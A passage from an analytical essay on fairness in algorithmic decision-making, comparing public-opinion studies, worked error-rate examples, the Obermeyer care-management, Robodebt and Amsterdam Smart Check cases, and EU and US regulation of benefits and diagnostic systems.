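The choice of measure also affects how a system is judged. The agency's predictions were 77% accurate for white job seekers and 72% for Black ones, a gap of 5 points, but the gap on the last measure in the table was 23 points. Students calculated the gap on the measure they had chosen, then all rated the same allocation for fairness on a seven-point scale. Those who had chosen accuracy rated it 4.2, while those who had chosen the last measure rated it 2.5.

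Differences in method can also make studies seem to disagree. Harrison, Hanson and colleagues (2020), in *An Empirical Study on the Perceived Fairness of Realistic, Imperfect Machine Learning Models*, asked 502 American online workers to compare pairs of models for granting bail. Participants tended to prefer equal false positive rates to equal accuracy, whereas demographic parity had dominated in Srivastava and colleagues' crime scenario.

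But the two models differed in more than fairness. The model with equal false positive rates was right for 79% of one racial group and 53% of the other, which averages 66% if the groups are the same size. The model with equal accuracy was right for 61% of each. Someone who only wanted the more accurate model would have made the same choice as someone who cared about false positives.

Some judgements are harder to shift. In *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms*, Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,193 American adults, about half on hiring and half on bail. Some read that the algorithm treated everyone equally ("fair"), some that it gave priority to historically marginalised groups ("affirmative"), and some that it gave priority to historically privileged groups ("discriminatory"), though the descriptions did not use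 these labels. The rest were told nothing about how it treated groups.

Participants of all political leanings approved of the fair algorithm and generally condemned the discriminatory one. They disagreed about the affirmative algorithm. For hiring, liberals rated it about as highly as the fair one, and conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one. For bail decisions, the same split appeared between participants from racial minorities and white participants. Some participants first read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination, but this had no significant effect on anyone's ratings. Information about injustice may influence people less than questions that steer them towards particular measures.

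The agreement on fair algorithms does not help an evaluator much. The description gave no error rates, so nobody had to choose between measures or give up accuracy. People who all want equal treatment can still disagree about whether a classifier provides it when its accuracy is the same across groups but its false negative rates differ.

Tong and colleagues wanted to find out how people judge a cancer prediction system when the disease is more common in one group than another. They did not state the true rates, because participants might not realise how easily a model can be accurate when a cancer is rare. Instead, they varied the accuracy of separate models for each race. Their result is therefore only indirect evidence of how people judge a system when the true rates differ between groups.

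Public judgements are also hard to interpret. In a study by Tong and colleagues, when the separate models for each race differed in accuracy, participants tended to rate keeping the difference as fairer even than raising the worse-served race to the other's level, which would have helped one race without harming the other. Tong and colleagues suggest that participants treated the original figures as a reference point. Participants may also have doubted that such an improvement was possible, or taken "fair" to mean "true to the data". Of the 194 people who finished the survey, the researchers kept only 85, excluding those who rushed, gave nearly the same rating throughout or answered repeated questions inconsistently. Most of those 85 considered themselves knowledgeable about machine learning, so a general sample would probably have had at least as much trouble with the survey.

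Surveys can detect a strong and simple objection, such as one to favouring privileged groups. They are much less reliable for finding out whether people want equal accuracy or equal false negative rates, which is the kind of choice an evaluator has to make.

### Reasons to give the public authority

Better surveys might solve these problems, but they would not show that agencies should follow the results. Wong argues in *Democratizing Algorithmic Fairness* that the public should have a say because choosing a fairness measure is a political decision. An imperfect system cannot satisfy every measure, and different measures serve different people, so a technician who picks one is taking a side. For example, a parole officer wants a flag from COMPAS to reliably predict reoffending, while a minority defendant wants to be no more likely than anyone else to be wrongly flagged.

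Wong also draws on philosophers who hold that it is generally wrong to impose serious risks on people without their consent. This principle gives the public a stronger claim to control benefits systems than diagnostic tools, because a patient can often decline an automated reading and ask for a doctor, while a claimant cannot apply for the benefit elsewhere. Collective control therefore has to substitute for claimants' individual consent, but a poll is a poor form of collective control if most respondents will never claim the benefit.

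In *Society-in-the-Loop*, Rahwan (2017) argues that experts alone cannot dictate a society's values, though he accepts much of the journalist Walter Lippmann's view that ordinary people could not be well enough informed to settle technical questions of policy. A statistician can calculate that closing a gap would lower accuracy by 5 points, but statistics cannot show whether closing it is worth that loss.

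Trust is a more practical reason to consider public judgements. Tong and colleagues warn that corrections people regard as unfair could undermine confidence in a system and discourage its use, which would be harmful if patients avoided screening as a result. Trust is a reason to find out what people think, but agencies can sometimes earn it without doing what people want. They could explain a good system better, but they could also win trust for a bad one, since people who understand a fairness rule poorly are less likely to object to it.

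Democratic control of a system requires more than public approval of it. In *Beyond Transparency*, Pamuk argues that opaque algorithms make it harder for citizens to scrutinise the state, and that the usual remedies, such as telling people what would have changed their result, still leave them dependent on experts and officials. Pamuk instead proposes explanations that would help the public examine how officials use their power. Survey respondents cannot scrutinise a system in this way, because they answer questions that someone else has chosen and cannot demand error rates that were left out of the survey.

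### Why a majority preference is not enough

A majority can accept harm that falls on other people. Suppose a new classifier makes 5 fewer mistakes among the 900 members of a majority and 10 more among the 100 members of a minority. It is less accurate overall and widens the gap between the groups, yet nine people in ten have a selfish reason to vote for it. Respondents are often less selfish. Bansak and Paulson's participants, for instance, gave extra weight to mistakes that harmed minorities. But an agency that commits to following the majority has no safeguard when the majority is selfish.

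Averages can also hide who holds which view. Two thirds of the participants in Lima and colleagues' research were white, so the average opinion of affirmative bail algorithms mainly reflected white opinion. That average cannot show whether the minority was right or wrong.

Rights limit what a majority may decide. A claimant who meets the legal conditions for a benefit is entitled to it even if most voters would accept her refusal in exchange for faster decisions. Discrimination law can also rule out popular systems. Lima and colleagues think their affirmative algorithm would probably be illegal in the United States but might be permissible in the European Union. But the law does not settle everything. Wong points out that an algorithm can disadvantage people because of patterns that no anti-discrimination law mentions, and that laws are slow to change.

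A more general objection is that believing something is fair does not make it fair. Harrison and colleagues describe an experiment by Saxena and colleagues, who asked how a loan officer should divide $50,000 between two applicants with different repayment rates. Participants rated giving everything to the better payer as fairer than an equal split only when the better payer was Black. We cannot tell from the ratings alone why they did so. They may have wanted to make up for past discrimination, a reason a lender could at least consider. But if they were just inconsistent, there is no reason to follow their judgements.

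*Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason* (Binns, 2017) offers a better test than popularity. Organisations that use algorithms owe a justification to the people they make decisions about, and Binns argues that it should meet the standard of public reason, the democratic ideal that those in power should justify their decisions by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept. Telling a wrongly refused claimant that most people preferred a measure does not meet that standard, but telling them that the measure keeps wrongful refusals low for every group might.

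Philosophers disagree about how much say the public should have. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against "Democratizing AI"*, raises five objections to involving more people in more decisions about AI, and argues that the demand for it rests on weak grounds. Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons*, reply that eight common sceptical arguments are misconceptions. They also note that people disagree about what democratising AI means. Someone can oppose setting policy by opinion poll and still want a legislature to set the rules for benefits algorithms.

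### Giving the public a limited role

The objections are weakest when every option is defensible. One compromise is therefore to set minimum standards and let the public choose among the systems that meet them. Of the three benefits systems compared earlier, the first wrongly refused 15% of the minority, the second 9% of both groups and the third 10% of the minority. A maximum wrongful refusal rate of 10% for any group would rule out the first system. The public could then choose between the second, which treats the groups equally, and the third, which makes 30 fewer wrongful refusals in total.

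Who sets the limit matters a great deal. At 9%, only the second system would pass, so the public would have nothing to decide. At 15%, all three would pass, and the minority would have little protection. A legislature or regulator could set the limit and justify it by the harm a refusal causes. Setting it this way is also a use of political authority, but courts can review the limit, and it does not change with every poll.

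Another compromise is to give more weight to the people a system affects. Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, consider it essential to take account of those most affected by algorithmic decisions, and the gap between claimants' and non-claimants' views of AI shows that the general public's views cannot be relied on to represent theirs. But the choice of weight can determine whether a system has majority support. Suppose 10% of the public are claimants, and 30% of claimants and 60% of everyone else support a system. Overall support is 57%, but it falls to 49% if each claimant counts five times.

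It is not always clear who is affected. Wrongly releasing a dangerous defendant may harm a stranger, and a benefits system affects taxpayers and people who may need help later, as well as current claimants.

Verheyden and colleagues recommend a different weighting, which gives more influence to people who can show that they understand the measures. This would protect decisions from confident mistakes. However, Saha and colleagues, who expect biased systems to do most harm to marginalised people, found that people with degrees understand the measures better. Weighting by comprehension could therefore reduce the influence of the people with most at stake. It would be fairer to use a comprehension test to find out who needs a better explanation, which Verheyden and colleagues also suggest.

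Deliberation gives people time for such explanations. In *EARN Fairness* (2024), Luo and colleagues propose explaining fairness measures to the people concerned, asking for their preferences, and having them review and negotiate the choice. Wong recommends accountability for reasonableness, a framework that Norman Daniels and James Sabin developed for deciding which treatments to fund. It requires decision-makers to publish their reasons, rely on reasons that fair-minded people would consider relevant, and let people challenge decisions. A welfare agency that followed it could give a refused claimant reasons as well as the result of a vote.

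Discussion does not correct every misunderstanding. Verheyden and colleagues warn that a participant who has strong opinions and misunderstands a measure could mislead a whole group, so organisers should check understanding before the discussion starts. Deliberation is also too slow and expensive to repeat for every threshold adjustment. It is better suited to choosing minimum standards and fairness measures than to routine testing.

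### Whether each domain needs its own standard

Even if public judgements had full authority, the fourth premise would not follow. A domain is a crude basis for setting standards because stakes and scarcity vary so much within it. If people care about stakes and scarcity, an agency would respect their views better by basing its standards on those features, whatever the domain.

The premise also depends on the public having a single preference in each domain. Americans' views on how to balance accuracy and fairness differ more by party than by domain, so a standard based on the average view would override a large minority. A standard set in one country may also not suit another, since Starke and colleagues found that almost all the research they reviewed came from Western democracies.

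The existing surveys also do not favour a different standard for each domain. Mourali and colleagues' participants leaned slightly towards equal impact, and those in *People can change, and patterns can be broken* leaned heavily towards accuracy, but the majority in each survey favoured the same standard across domains.

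## Evaluating a diagnostic tool and a benefits system

If the domain does not determine the right standard, an evaluator has to look at what a particular system does. The same questions apply to a cancer classifier and a benefits system:

- What does the system predict, and is that the right thing to predict?
- Whom does each kind of error harm, and how badly?
- Can anyone put an error right in time?
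- Is anything scarce?
- Which groups should the evaluator compare, and on what measure?
- Who decides how much accuracy to give up for a smaller gap?

The answers can differ between two medical systems as much as between a hospital and a welfare office.

### Whether the system predicts the right thing

American health systems have used a commercial algorithm to choose patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses extra attention from nurses and doctors. The algorithm predicted how much each patient's care would cost. In 2019 Ziad Obermeyer and colleagues reported in *Science* that Black patients were sicker than white patients with the same score. The predictions looked fair because both groups went on to cost about the same. However, the health system spent less on Black patients than on equally ill white patients, partly because Black patients had worse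 access to care, and the algorithm treated low spending as a sign of good health.

Obermeyer and colleagues calculated that removing this disparity would raise Black patients' share of those automatically selected for extra help from 17.7% to 46.5%. They then worked with the developer on a version that predicted a mix of health and cost, which reduced the disparity by 84% without making the algorithm worse at identifying sick patients. The original had looked accurate only because its developer judged it by how well it predicted cost instead of health.

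Australia's Robodebt scheme also measured the wrong thing, though it involved no machine learning. People's benefits depended on what they earned in each fortnight. From 2016 the government compared the income they had reported each fortnight with their annual income in tax records. When it lacked details of their actual pay, it spread the annual figure evenly over the year. Suppose a woman earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost her job and claimed benefits for the other half. Averaging gives her A$1,000 in every fortnight, so she appears to have hidden income throughout her claim.

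The government sent people debt notices on this basis and left them to disprove the debts, sometimes with payslips from years earlier. In 2019 it conceded in court that a debt calculated in this way was unlawful. The judge who approved a settlement in 2021 found that the government had claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. In 2025 the government agreed to pay another A$475 million in compensation. Comparing error rates between groups would have missed the main problem, because Robodebt would have been just as unlawful if false accusations had been equally common in every group.

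Amsterdam's Smart Check had a less obvious problem with the outcome it was trained to predict. The city trained it on 3,400 past investigations, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025), so it could have learned any bias in investigators' verdicts. Lighthouse Reports found that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged only about 7% of people on benefits. A model trained on such cases can easily overestimate wrongdoing among ordinary applicants.

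Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who informally advised Amsterdam, asked why the city did not instead build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but had not applied. Such a system would need a different evaluation, because a false positive would mean an unnecessary letter rather than an unnecessary investigation.

### The same error rates in benefits and in cancer diagnosis

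Suppose 10,000 people apply for a benefit, 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B, and 70% of each group are entitled to it. An agency can choose between two versions of a system that decides their claims.

| Entitled people wrongly refused | Version X | Version Y |
|---|---|---|
| Group A (5,600 entitled) | 280 (5%) | 448 (8%) |
| Group B (1,400 entitled) | 210 (15%) | 112 (8%) |
| Total | 490 (7%) | 560 (8%) |

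Choosing Y means 98 fewer wrongful refusals in group B but 168 more in group A. Y is 1 point less accurate among entitled people but closes a 10-point gap, so it is the better version for anyone who would give up more than 0.1 points of accuracy to close the gap by 1 point (an exchange rate above 0.1).

Now suppose the same versions check 10,000 patients for cancer, again 8,000 from group A and 2,000 from group B. Of these patients, 200 have cancer, 160 in A and 40 in B. At the same error rates, X misses 8 cancers in group A and 6 in group B, 14 in total. Y misses 16 on average, 12.8 in A and 3.2 in B. The break-even exchange rate is again 0.1.

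A missed cancer usually does far more harm than a refused claim, but X makes fewer errors in both settings, so it does less total harm in each if all errors in that setting are equally harmful. In both settings, Y adds about 1.7 errors in group A for each one it prevents in group B. Y therefore does less harm if an average error hurts someone in group B more than 1.7 times as much as someone in group A. This could be true of refused benefits if people in group B have fewer savings, and of missed cancers if they tend to see a doctor later. An evaluator can investigate both possibilities without asking anyone how much they value equality.

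The table also leaves out the opposite error, such as a false alarm that leads to a needless biopsy. If a missed cancer is 50 times as harmful as a needless biopsy, preventing more than 100 needless biopsies would justify Y's two extra missed cancers. In benefits, paying someone who is not entitled helps that person and costs taxpayers money. An evaluator must decide how to weigh one person's hardship against a loss spread across millions of people.

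Wilms and Heitz (2026), in *Fairness vs Performance*, make these judgements explicit by giving a value to each of the four combinations of decision and true outcome, according to how it affects the person concerned. For example, a treatment may help someone who has the disease and harm someone who does not. Many common fairness measures do not reflect this difference because they count decisions regardless of their effects.

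### Appeals and second readings

A refused claimant knows that the agency has refused her and can appeal. Suppose 60% of the wrongly refused people in group A get the decision corrected before it does serious harm, but only 30% in group B do, perhaps because fewer of them can find an adviser. The number of people left with a wrongful refusal would be:

| Still wrongly refused after appeals | Version X | Version Y |
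|---|---|---|
| Group A | 112 (2.0%) | 179 (3.2%) |
| Group B | 147 (10.5%) | 78 (5.6%) |
| Total | 259 | about 258 |

X's advantage of 70 fewer wrongful refusals has disappeared. Y no longer treats the groups equally either, because a gap of 2.4 points appears after the first decision. An agency that measures errors only at the first decision could therefore choose the wrong version. It could also do more good by helping people in group B appeal than by adjusting the algorithm.

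Appeals do not help with missed cancers in the same way, because a patient told that her mole is harmless has no obvious reason to object. The clinic has to look for its own mistakes, for instance by arranging a follow-up appointment or having a dermatologist read the image again.

Suppose the clinic uses version X, which also raises a false alarm for 20% of healthy patients in each group. It clears 1,574 people in group B, 6 of whom have cancer. If a dermatologist rechecks all their images and catches half of the missed cancers, the total missed across both groups falls from 14 to 11. Group B's rate of missed cancers falls to 7.5%, while group A's stays at 5%. For group B, this is better than X alone, and for group A it is no worse, as long as the clinic pays for extra dermatologist time rather than taking it from group A's appointments. Someone would then need an exchange rate above 1 to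 prefer Y, which is ten times the previous threshold.

With enough dermatologists, patients in group A should get a second reading too. If time is short, there is a good reason to start with group B. The clinic would find one missed cancer for every 525 second readings in group B, compared with one for every 1,570 in group A. A doctor who cared only about finding as many cancers as possible would also start with group B.

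A benefits agency can do something similar. If X correctly refuses everyone who is not entitled, it refuses 810 people in group B, 210 of them wrongly. A caseworker who reviewed all 810 and caught half of the mistakes would correct 105 refusals, or about one for every eight reviews, a much higher rate than from rereading images of moles. Selecting cases for review by ethnicity may be unlawful, but the agency could look for the cause of the errors and review, for example, every refusal that involves foreign documents.

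An evaluator should look for such options before asking anyone to choose between X and Y. Wilms and Heitz proved that, for a wide class of fairness measures, the best trade-offs between performance and fairness come from setting a separate threshold for each group on people's predicted probabilities. No other rule beats these trade-offs on both performance and fairness. But the proof assumes that the information about each person is fixed, and a second reading adds information, so it can do better than any threshold.

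Their results also show a risk in optimising a fairness measure too literally, because some measures can make it optimal to favour people with a lower probability of success over those with a higher one. For instance, a programme that must have the same success rate among participants from each group may reach that target by turning away the strongest candidates from one of them.

### When there is not enough for everyone

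The only scarce resource in the example was caseworkers' and dermatologists' time, but care-management programmes have a limited number of places. A change in budget can therefore change the gaps between groups, even if the algorithm stays the same.

*The Paradox of Prioritization in Public Sector Algorithms* (Moon and Guha, 2026) analyses agencies that rank people by need and help the highest category first, then the next, until the money runs out. Suppose two groups have 500 members each. The highest category contains 80 people from one group and 20 from the other, and the next contains 150 from each.

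| Places available | First group helped | Second group helped | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 46% | 34% | 12 points | 1.4 |
| 100 | 16% | 4% | 12 points | 4 |

With fewer places, the difference is still 12 points, but members of the first group are four times as likely to get help as members of the second, up from 1.4 times. Moon and Guha show that the relative gap can grow without limit as resources shrink, even when the ranking contains no errors and everyone in the same category has an equal chance.

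An evaluator therefore needs to test a scarce allocation at the budget the agency will have, and report both the difference and the ratio. A large ratio does not prove that the ranking is unfair, since the first group may have more people in urgent need. But if the ranking depends on a poor measure of need, as in care management, the mistakes under a small budget are concentrated in the few places available. Moon and Guha also consider giving each category a fixed share of the budget. This prevents the agency from excluding lower categories altogether, but some people with greater need go without.

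### Which groups to compare

Amsterdam wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly, so it compared the share of all applicants in each group whom Smart Check wrongly flagged. Lighthouse Reports found that the first model wrongly flagged 17.7% of non-Dutch applicants and 13.7% of Dutch applicants, which made non-Dutch applicants about 30% more likely to be wrongly flagged.

The measure understated the problem for honest applicants. Investigators judged that a larger share of non-Dutch applications warranted investigation, so a smaller share of non-Dutch applicants could be wrongly flagged. Among applicants who had done nothing to warrant investigation, non-Dutch applicants were 70% more likely to be wrongly flagged. An honest non-Dutch applicant has good reason to care more about this comparison than about the original measure.

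The city tried to correct the model by changing how much each past case counted in training. For applicants with a non-Western nationality, it gave less weight to cases that had warranted investigation and more weight to those that had not, and it did the opposite for applicants with a Western nationality. In tests, this nearly eliminated the gap in wrongful flags between the two groups. But the city had not looked at whether applicants had children, and the gap between full-time parents and other applicants grew.

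In the live pilot of nearly 1,600 applications, the bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations, though the city had wanted fewer, and was barely better than caseworkers at finding applications that needed investigating.

Some of the reversal may be due to chance. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 15.0% of the men and 18.3% of the women. A difference at least that large would occur about one time in thirteen even if the model treated men and women alike. The disappointing number of investigations is harder to explain by chance. Lighthouse Reports thinks the threshold was probably too low, which the city could have corrected, but a low threshold would not explain why the bias changed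 direction.

Small numbers are a greater problem in cancer diagnosis than in benefits decisions. In the invented example, the classifier missed 6 of 40 cancers in group B, so its true rate of missed cancers could plausibly be between 7% and 29%. The benefits system wrongly refused 210 of 1,400 entitled people, which puts its true rate between about 13% and 17%. A hospital may need to combine its results with those of other hospitals to tell whether there is a gap between groups, while a large benefits agency can find out from its own cases. Both must also check the people their systems cleared of cancer or refused benefits, since the missed cancers and wrongful refusals are among them.

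An evaluation should also compare a system with the process it would replace. Amsterdam tested its caseworkers and found that they were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch applicants. When the city ended its Smart Check pilot in November 2023, it went back to relying on those caseworkers. That may still have been the right decision, because Smart Check had not proved better, but ending the pilot did not remove bias from the city's investigations.

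### Whose exchange rate

City officials chose Amsterdam's fairness measure. They consulted the Participation Council, whose 15 members included benefit recipients and advocates. The council persuaded them to use fewer variables and leave out age, but it wrote in March 2022 that the city should stop the experiment. According to the Pulitzer Center, the council argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, so using an algorithm on every applicant was disproportionate. The city continued for more than a year and spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on consultants.

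The council did not want the city to use any such model, so its objection cannot be expressed as an amount of accuracy it would give up for a smaller gap between groups. An evaluation that offers affected people only versions X and Y cannot record that objection. Officials should first ask whether the people concerned accept the system's purpose, and ask about trade-offs only if they do. A minimum standard, such as a 10% limit on these errors in any group, would then rule out version X unless a second reading or review reduced its mistakes.

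Professionals often make the choice instead, and they may be more willing to trade accuracy for fairness than to measure the result. In *From Awareness to Action*, most of the participating public-health researchers in the Netherlands would accept some loss of accuracy for fairness. But 81% reported little or no ongoing fairness monitoring and bias training in a project of theirs. Only 14% said their group used formal fairness metrics or similar statistical methods, and 45% had done nothing to evaluate and reduce bias in the project they described.

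These figures do not show how much accuracy the researchers would give up in diagnosing cancer. The question about accuracy concerned an app that gave lifestyle recommendations, where a mistake matters little, and the aim was equal access for people on different incomes. The question about monitoring also covered staff training, so some researchers may monitor fairness more than their answers suggest. Still, a team that gives up accuracy without measuring the gap afterwards cannot know whether fairness has improved. Without the measurements it kept taking during the pilot, Amsterdam would not have learned that its correction had failed.

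### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act treats both kinds of system as high-risk, but under different rules. Annex III lists high-risk uses, which include public authorities' use of AI to decide who is eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A medical system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, that an independent body must assess under existing device law.

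| | Public benefits | Medical devices |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk requirements apply from | 2 December 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Who assesses the system beforehand | Its provider | An independent body, as part of the device assessment |
| Must a public body assess the effects on fundamental rights before using it? | Yes | Not under the AI Act |
| Does the AI Act give the person concerned a right to an explanation? | Yes, for decisions with significant effects | No |

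As of December 2026, the main requirements for high-risk systems do not yet apply to either the diagnostic tool or the benefits system. They were originally due to apply to benefits systems in August 2026 and to medical devices in August 2027. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* lists the new dates. A system already in use on those dates is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A benefits agency could run an old model for more than three years without meeting the requirements.

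Once the Act's requirements apply, providers will have to examine their data for bias, state how accurate their systems are and monitor them in use. The Act does not specify a fairness measure or how much accuracy to give up for fairness. A provider could report either version of the invented system accurately and still have to justify its choice on other grounds, including under discrimination law.

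The 2026 regulation makes gaps between groups easier to measure. Many agencies and hospitals hesitate to collect data on ethnicity or health because privacy law protects it. The regulation lets developers and users of AI systems process such data to detect and correct bias when doing so is strictly necessary and no other data would work. They must restrict access to the data and delete it once they have corrected the bias.

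The medical route may change again. The same regulation exempted machinery, but not medical devices, from most of the Act's direct requirements, which Morgan Lewis' *Recent EU and UK Medical Devices Developments* (2026) describes as regrettable for manufacturers. Taylor Wessing's *Update AI enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) reports that the European Commission has proposed making device law the main framework for medical AI. The European Parliament is due to vote in December 2026 on simplifying the device rules, according to Redacción Médica's *La Eurocámara votará en diciembre la simplificación de los reglamentos* (2026).

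### What American rules require

The United States has no single law like the AI Act. The Food and Drug Administration generally regulates software that analyses medical images as a medical device. Some tools that advise doctors are exempt, but only if they do not analyse images and doctors can review the basis for their recommendations.

A separate federal rule from 2024 prohibits hospitals, insurers and others that receive federal health funding from discriminating through tools that support decisions about patient care. The rule gave them until May 2025 to start making reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, sex, age, disability or similar characteristics as inputs, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from them. A search for such inputs would not have revealed the racial bias in the care-management algorithm, because its developer had left race out. The general ban on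 discrimination would still have applied, but someone would have had to compare how ill the patients were to find the bias.

A White House memorandum of April 2025 presumes that AI used by federal agencies is "high-impact" if it is the main basis for diagnosing patients or deciding requests for important federal benefits. Agencies had a year to introduce safeguards for these systems, including testing before use, an impact assessment, ongoing monitoring, human oversight and a way to appeal, though officials can grant waivers.

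The memorandum does not bind the states, which run unemployment insurance and food assistance. It would not have covered Michigan's unemployment system, which the Pulitzer Center says falsely accused 40,000 people of fraud.
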